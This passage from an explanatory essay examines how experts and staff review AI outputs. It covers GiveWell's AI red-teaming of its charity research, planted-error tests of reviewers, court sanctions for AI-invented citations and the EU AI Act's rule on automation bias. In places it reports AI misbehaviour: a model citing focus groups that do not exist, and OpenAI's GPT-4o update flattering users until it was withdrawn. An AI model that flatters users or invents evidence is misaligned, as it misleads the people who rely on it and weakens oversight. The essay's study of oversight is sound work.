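Figures in the second column benefit from averaging, so a higher figure there doesn't mean the model is a better judge than an expert. GPT-5 Pro also rated papers 6.4 points higher than the experts on a scale from 0 to 100, and avoided very high and very low ratings. Its training data may have included some of the papers or discussions of them.

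A rating is also less useful to an author than a list of faults. Klotzbücher and colleagues took 14 papers and compared the problems found by a later model, GPT-5.2 Pro, with those the experts had raised. The model found nearly all the experts' concerns on some papers and missed important ones on others. GPT-5.2 Pro also decided which concerns matched, so people need to check this comparison.

### Experts as the standard of truth

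Many of the experiments described earlier use experts' judgments to decide whether an AI output is right. If experts disagree as much as The Unjournal's do, even a perfect rater will seem to make mistakes. Suppose experts' ratings differ from a paper's true quality only through unrelated errors. A correlation of 0.43 between two experts then implies that a rater who always knew the true quality would have a correlation of only √0.43, or about 0.66, with a single expert, and about 0.77 with the averages in the GPT-5 Pro comparison.

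More experts make a better standard. If r is the correlation between two experts, then the correlation between the average ratings of two separate panels, each with k experts, is

kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

If individual experts' ratings correlate at 0.43, the average ratings of separate panels would correlate at 0.60 with two experts per panel, 0.79 with five and 0.88 with ten. But averaging reduces only the errors that experts make independently. If a whole field has accepted a mistaken result, adding more of its experts to the panel won't correct the mistake.

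How much this matters depends on the question. Whether Crawford wrote a particular book is a matter of fact, which is better checked in a library catalogue than by a panel. Two economists who disagree about the importance of a paper may both be reasonable, because one cares more about its policy lessons and the other about its method. The Unjournal's figures don't show that experts disagree as much about facts in their own field.

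Even on factual questions, an expert's objection doesn't always mean the AI is wrong. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and an expert 90% of the time on questions with two possible answers, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the model is right about 68% of the time. The organisation should therefore ask the expert for a reason, such as a statute or a measurement, and check it.

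### Conditions for useful review

The expert needs to know the particular subject of the output, and this is the best-tested condition. In the mammogram experiment, for example, experience helped radiologists catch wrong suggestions. Those radiologists were not outside reviewers, so applying the result to outside reviewers is an inference. The expert's specialty may also have to match the subject closely. A specialist in government computer systems could have read Deloitte's report without noticing anything odd about the legal references. Zhai and colleagues labelled each of their 689 uncertain questions with the kind of specialist needed to settle it.

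Experts should also form a judgement before they see the AI's answer or the insiders' verdict. For outside review, this is an inference from the arithmetic, since an expert who knows that a firm's partners have approved a report may look less hard at the passages the partners missed. The experiments on answering first involved people working alone with an AI, and gave the practice little support. Answering first is also practical only for short questions. Before reading a chatbot's answer, a barrister can say how much notice a tenant must receive, but can't write a 237-page report just to check one. With a long document, the organisation can at least avoid telling the expert which sections its own staff have approved.

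Experts need enough time to check sources and enough pay to justify that time. The five-minute rule in Humanity's Last Exam and the workload at NeurIPS both suggest this, but neither case compared hurried reviewers with unhurried ones, so this condition is also inferred. Pay can also give experts a stake in the verdict, which outside review is meant to avoid. An expert who hopes for another contract may soften their criticism, so the fee should not depend on the verdict, and someone other than the output's author should choose the expert.

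Finally, an expert should be free to publish their disagreement. This is an inference, mainly from the Deloitte case. On the day DEWR heard from the journalist, it asked Deloitte for an answer by close of business. A private note from Rudge might have had the same effect, but the department could have ignored it more easily.

Publishing evaluations doesn't force anyone to act on them, however. The Unjournal posts its evaluations openly but has no power to reject a paper. Of the 57 evaluations that Klotzbücher and colleagues tracked, 16 received a formal written response from the authors. There is clear evidence that at least five papers were substantially revised in response to the experts, and authors said they intended to update another seven. Without a comparison group of private evaluations, these figures can't show how much publishing the evaluations contributed.

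## How an organisation can arrange its checks

Outside experts are expensive, so an organisation that uses AI widely has to decide which outputs they should review, which its own staff can handle and which need little review at all. GiveWell, an American nonprofit that researches charities and directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year to the programmes it finds most cost-effective, faced a similar choice in 2025. Its staff asked AI models to criticise their research and got far more criticisms than they could investigate.

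### GiveWell's AI critics

GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (January 2026) describes how staff used AI to red team their research in six areas between May and September 2025. Red teaming means deliberately looking for ways one's own work could be wrong.

ChatGPT first compiled a 15-to-20-page overview of the academic literature on a topic. GiveWell staff then gave this overview to a model along with GiveWell's reports and internal documents. They told the model to draft 20 to 30 possible critiques, check whether the report already covered each one, estimate how much each could matter and keep the best 15. They tried Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5 Pro, all since surpassed, and found ChatGPT's critiques the most consistently useful. Staff spent about 75 minutes on each topic, with 15 minutes to gather the documents and run the prompts and an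 hour to review the results.

| Area | Critiques | Worth investigating | Of those, new to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water chlorination | about 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Treatment of acute malnutrition | about 25 | 2 | 1 |
| Syphilis screening and treatment | about 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Malaria vaccines | about 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Seasonal malaria medicine | three separate runs | 3 | 0 |
| Bed nets | about 15 | 3 | 1 |

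Staff judged that about 85% of the critiques either were based on a misunderstanding of GiveWell's work or were unlikely to affect its conclusions. Their informal impression was that the useful share had risen to around 30% by December 2025 with newer models. Of the 17 critiques in the table that staff kept, 11 were concerns staff already had but had left out of the documents they gave the models.

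One of the new critiques concerned the treatment of malnourished children. Programmes weigh a child on admission, when the child is usually at their worst, and again at discharge. Weight fluctuates anyway, so some of the apparent gain would have happened without treatment. GiveWell agreed that this probably inflates its estimate of the benefit.

Another critique combined a reasonable concern with false evidence. The concern was that free chlorine dispensers might give local officials less reason to invest in piped water, and the evidence was a set of focus groups supposedly held in Kenya and Malawi in 2024. When staff asked about the focus groups, the model could not substantiate them, and a quick literature search found nothing. GiveWell still found the concern plausible and planned to ask local officials and experts about it. By judging the concern separately from the evidence, GiveWell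 avoided both dismissing it because of an invented source and overestimating how well supported it was.

GiveWell found that the AI helped most on topics where GiveWell's staff had reviewed the least of the existing literature. On syphilis, it pointed them to studies they had not yet examined, though their own later search found others it had missed. On bed nets, which they had studied thoroughly, it rarely raised anything new. The counts in the table are too small to show this difference (two new concerns against one), so the finding depends mostly on the staff's impressions. Replying to comments on a forum post about the experiment, GiveWell added that the method also works poorly for new programmes with little published research, such as malaria vaccines. One commenter asked whether staff would have learned more by spending the same time reading the literature themselves, but GiveWell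 had not rigorously compared the two.

### Staff who judged criticism of their own work

The 85% figure is hard to interpret because the people who decided which critiques were useful belonged to the teams whose research the AI had criticised. GiveWell does not discuss this problem. These staff could readily spot misunderstandings, such as a complaint about a data source that GiveWell doesn't use. But they also had a stake in the verdict, and people easily find reasons to dismiss criticism of a conclusion they have defended for years. Some of the 85% of critiques that staff set aside may therefore have deserved more attention.

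Staff also got the most help in the areas where they were least able to check it. Someone who hasn't read the syphilis literature will find more that is new in an AI's critique, but will be less able to tell whether it is right. This danger was limited because staff treated useful critiques as leads to investigate, not as facts. Staff knew enough about bed nets to judge the critiques, but the low yield could mean either that the AI had little to add or that experienced staff were hard to persuade.

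Some of the critiques that staff kept had independent support. For example, an external reviewer had separately raised the concern that adding malaria vaccines could overstretch health workers. But no outside expert assessed the discarded critiques, so nobody knows how many were sound. Suppose the AI writes 100 critiques and staff discard 85. If 5% of the discarded critiques are sound, staff lose about four good ones. If 20% are sound, they lose 17, more than the 15 they keep.

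An outside specialist could narrow this range by reading 30 of the 85 discarded critiques, chosen at random. If none of the 30 were sound, it would be unlikely that more than about 10% of the 85 were, though that could still mean eight or nine sound critiques.

Whether staff should follow up a critique depends on how much effort that takes and how much harm missing a sound one would do. If checking a critique takes 1 unit of effort and missing a sound one does 10 units of harm, then any critique with more than a 10% chance of being sound is worth checking. GiveWell has directed more than $380 million to bed-net programmes since 2014, so a serious flaw in the bed-net research could cost far more than a few hours of staff time.

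### A rival method

GiveWell invited others to try their own methods, and a forum user who did so argued in *GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem* that the fault lay in giving one model everything at once. The user's system divides the work among several AI agents. One splits the research into narrow questions, and others look for weaknesses in each, seeing only the relevant material. Another checks every citation and factual claim, and another runs GiveWell's own spreadsheet to see how much each concern would change the result. Two more then debate the critiques, and a final agent writes up the ones that remain.

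On water chlorination, the system produced 31 critiques, of which 30 passed the fact-check and 28 survived the argument. The user reported no invented citations and a cost of about $30. But the success rate of about 90% isn't comparable with GiveWell's 15%, because AI agents rather than GiveWell's staff decided what counted as a success. The user acknowledged that the filters might be too permissive. If the checking agents share the mistakes of the agents that wrote the critiques, a high pass rate may show only that the agents agree.

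Readers also objected that GiveWell's published results might have leaked into the analysis, and that the improvement could have come from the model, since the user had run Claude while GiveWell had preferred ChatGPT. The user replied that any decent model would have given the same result, but showing this would require comparing the two systems with the same model in both.

GiveWell's Brendan Phillips replied that the organisation had since built its own system of several agents, most of them playing different kinds of critic, and that it performed better than the published one, but he gave no figures. A fair test would mix the two systems' critiques and have GiveWell's staff and an outside specialist judge them without knowing which system produced each one.

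### Sorting outputs by stakes and ease of checking

An organisation can get more from the same amount of checking if it sorts AI outputs by how much harm an error would do and how easy the error would be to find.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Little harm if wrong** | The user checks, and a colleague samples a few | Use it, tell readers its limits, and sample a few |
| **Serious harm if wrong** | Check every one, by machine where possible | Pay an outside expert, or don't use the model |

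Suppose a housing charity produces 1,000 AI-assisted documents a month and has time to check 100. Of these documents, 900 are internal notes, where an error does 1 unit of harm. The other 100 are letters advising tenants, where an error does 50 units. In both groups, 5% of documents contain an error, and a reviewer catches 70% of the errors in the documents they check. Checking 100 documents at random would prevent about 21 units of harm a month, while checking all 100 letters would prevent 175.

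The charity can get this benefit only if somebody sorts the documents correctly, which also takes knowledge. A list of references can look like routine paperwork even when a court or a government department will rely on it. The charity should therefore spend a little of its checking time on a random sample of the notes, even though each check there prevents less harm on average. If the sample turns up a serious mistake, the charity knows it has put some documents in the wrong group.

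### Checks that a machine can do

Some outputs are easy to check because a program can test them, which is more reliable than asking another model for its opinion. A proof checker such as Lean can test every step of an argument that no one has time to read, as happened with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. People still have to confirm that the statement in the program is the one they meant to prove. A program can also run an AI's code on a set of tests, but a person has to decide whether the tests cover what matters.

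Checks on legal citations can be divided fairly clearly between programs and people. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to court rules that requires filings to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". A program can check both but, as with the Deloitte report's references, a person still has to read the case to see whether it supports the argument.

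Finding a case in a court's own records is a better check than asking a second AI tool whether it exists, because the lawyer doesn't need to know how reliable the tool is. UNC Law Library cites research from 2025 in which AI legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, though newer versions may do better.

### Sampling what reviewers rejected

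If outside experts see only the outputs that staff accepted, they can estimate how many errors get through but not how many good answers staff reject. The organisation should give the experts a mix of accepted and rejected outputs, without labels, so that they don't know what the staff decided.

Suppose staff accept 800 outputs and reject 200. An expert examines 40 from each group, and finds that 4 of the accepted ones are wrong and 10 of the rejected ones are right. Scaled up, this suggests the following totals:

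| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by staff | 720 | 80 |
| Rejected by staff | 50 | 150 |

Staff therefore accept about 94% of right outputs (720 of 770) and 35% of wrong ones (80 of 230). These figures give a d′ of about 1.9, which means staff are fairly good at telling right outputs from wrong ones, and a c of about −0.6, which means they lean towards accepting outputs.

Forty outputs from each group give only rough estimates, and the experts will make mistakes too. The method also requires the organisation to keep the outputs it rejects, which it may have to arrange. For example, a chatbot user who dislikes an answer usually asks again, and nobody records the first answer.

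### Recording reasons

Recording why a reviewer rejected an output is more useful than recording only the rejection. The 85% of critiques that GiveWell's staff rejected include some that were wrong and others that were right but too minor to matter. If staff had recorded the reason for each rejection, an outside specialist could have concentrated on the critiques rejected as minor, where the decision depends most on judgement. A recorded reason such as "the model cites a focus group that doesn't exist" also makes it easier for a colleague to notice that the underlying concern might still be valid.

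Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, explain that one mistaken decision is rarely enough to show that a reviewer was biased, because the bias appears only over many decisions. Records of those decisions can reveal it. They suggest that experts could check when reviewers approved outputs. For example, someone who approves a 40-page report 30 seconds after opening it probably hasn't read it.

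Writing reasons takes time, and a hurried reviewer may paste the same sentence into every review. It is probably enough to require a reason when a reviewer overrules the model or accepts an output with serious consequences, and to ask for one in a random sample of other cases.

### Planting errors to test reviewers

An organisation can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by planting some itself. Suppose a manager adds 20 errors to a long AI-written report and keeps a list of them. Reviewers who don't know which errors are planted catch 12 of the 20, and also find 18 real ones. They caught 60% of the planted errors. If they also caught 60% of the real ones, then

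estimated real errors = real errors found × (errors planted / planted errors caught) = 18 × (20 / 12) = 30

So about 12 real errors are still undetected in the report. The manager removes the 8 planted errors that the reviewers missed, then decides whether about 12 errors are few enough to publish or someone else should read the report first.

The estimate is less precise than it looks. With only 20 planted errors, the reviewers' true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%, which would put the number of real errors between 22 and 50 and the number still hidden between 4 and 32.

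It also depends on planted errors being as hard to spot as real ones, which is difficult to arrange. A manager can easily change a date or misspell a name, but a model's real errors may be subtle misreadings of the law. If reviewers catch 60% of the planted errors but only 30% of the real ones, the report contains 60 real errors and 42 are still hidden. Managers can make planted errors more realistic by reusing the model's mistakes from earlier reports that reviewers found only later. Even these will be somewhat too easy to spot, because somebody eventually found them.

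The test may also change how reviewers behave. People who expect planted errors will probably look harder than usual. Planting errors also makes errors more common, and in Matzen and colleagues' experiment, people caught fewer errors when the system seldom made them. Reviewers may therefore do better in an announced test than in an ordinary week. An organisation that plants a few errors all the time would reduce this difference, and might also keep its reviewers alert.

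Planted errors measure only false acceptances. To measure false rejections, the manager can also plant correct outputs that look surprising, such as an accurate summary of a ruling that few people know. GiveWell could test its staff by mixing the AI's critiques with some that outside experts had already judged to be sound. If staff discarded half of those, the 85% figure would be much weaker evidence about the AI.

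### When testers' doubts lost to users' approval

Catching a problem is of little use if the people in charge discount the reviewers' warnings. OpenAI discounted such warnings when it released a GPT-4o update, then withdrew the update in April 2025 because it made the model flatter users excessively. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of the decision.

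Before the launch, automated tests generally looked good. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which gave a small number of users the new version to compare it with the old one, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, and none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the favourable test results and what it called the testers' "subjective flags", and it launched the update.

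The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later described the launch as "the wrong call".

The users' approval was weaker evidence than it seemed because the fault itself could have increased it. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and OpenAI notes that such feedback can favour agreeable responses. The A/B tests also relied on users' ratings and preferences, so a model that had learned to please users would probably do well in them. The testers judged the model against OpenAI's written description of how it should behave, so their doubts were a more independent check.

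OpenAI promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality flaws as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, consider an early trial phase for volunteers, and publish known limitations with each update.

The testers' doubts look justified in hindsight, but OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had doubts about updates that turned out to be fine. If one update in 20 is seriously flawed, and testers object to half of all updates, including every flawed one, then nine in ten of their objections are false alarms. Blocking every launch that someone finds slightly off would then reject many good updates. A less disruptive response is to test whether the doubt is justified. OpenAI could have delayed the update for a few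 days while staff checked whether the model praised bad plans or agreed with false statements more often than the old version did.

### Who answers for the result

People are more likely to check an output if they will have to answer for it. Courts have held lawyers answerable for filing citations that an AI invented, though the penalties vary widely. In a Delaware case reported in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them but not on the third, who had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. In New York, a lawyer lost the case over false citations and then had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

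Penalties have not stopped people from submitting AI-invented material to courts. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about such material. *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype* (Mukunda, 2026) reports that the database had about 90 entries in the spring of 2025 and 1,333 a year later. By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, according to the legal software company Vaquill. We can't tell from these numbers whether sanctions deter anyone, because lawyers now use AI much more and judges are more likely to look for invented cases.

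Even a firm with strict rules can fail to follow them. In April 2026 the Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a bankruptcy judge for an emergency motion with invented cases and misquoted authorities. The firm's mandatory training already told lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything", and its manual required them to check every AI-generated citation (Wilbur, 2026, *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*). The lawyers did not follow these rules, and the firm's ordinary citation check missed the errors too. The opposing lawyers found them, as they had both the knowledge to recognise a false citation and a reason to look for one.

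Before anyone uses an output, the organisation should name the person who answers for it. Otherwise the drafter may rely on the checker to find mistakes while the checker assumes that the drafter has already looked. The named person needs enough time to check the output and the authority to reject it. If they answer only for the errors they miss, they have a reason to reject anything doubtful, so the organisation should also ask them about the good outputs they rejected.

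### The European Union's rule on automation bias

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include some used in education, credit scoring and asylum decisions, and safety components of certain products. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely too much on a system's output, which is known as automation bias. They must also be able to understand the system's limits, override it and stop it.

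Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, which is a form of sorting by stakes. Its strictest rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. At least two competent people must separately verify each identification before anyone acts on it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities are exempt where EU or national law considers this requirement disproportionate.

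None of this applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as in education, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product. Systems already in use by those dates will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Most everyday uses of a chatbot, such as drafting a charity's guide to eviction law, are unlikely to count as high-risk.

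Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the rule explicitly requires the provider to make overseers aware of automation bias, but much of the bias arises in the organisation that uses the system, which sets the overseers' workload, training and deadlines. They argue that those organisations should have a similar duty. They also warn that a provider might try to meet its duty by just displaying a notice. In Kıyak and colleagues' trial, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes had no measurable effect on how often students followed its advice.

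The rule also names only one bias. Laux and Ruschemeier note that providers could respond by making overseers so suspicious that they reject correct outputs. A regulator would often find it hard to prove either error, because there may be no agreed right answer. For example, a provider and an employer may disagree about whether an AI's selection of job candidates was fair.

A more basic objection is that requiring human oversight can make an unreliable system look safe. Green (2022) argues that these requirements give "a false sense of security" and let vendors and public agencies avoid responsibility for the harm their algorithms do. Johannes Walter, an economics researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, says too many people see human oversight as "a panacea".

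This objection is strong where the law requires only that a person be present. Article 14 also requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively, and Laux and Ruschemeier argue that regulators should hold companies to the word "effectively". But a company could still meet the requirement on paper with a trained reviewer, a warning and a stop button, and never find out how many errors the reviewer misses. Sullivan & Cromwell's training and written rule did not stop the motion.

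Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that their form of oversight works, before a democratic body decides whether to approve it. Tests with planted errors and samples of rejected outputs could supply some of that evidence. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing every oversight arrangement by experiment might be the best way to address automation bias, but they doubt that European lawmakers will require anything so costly for all high-risk systems.
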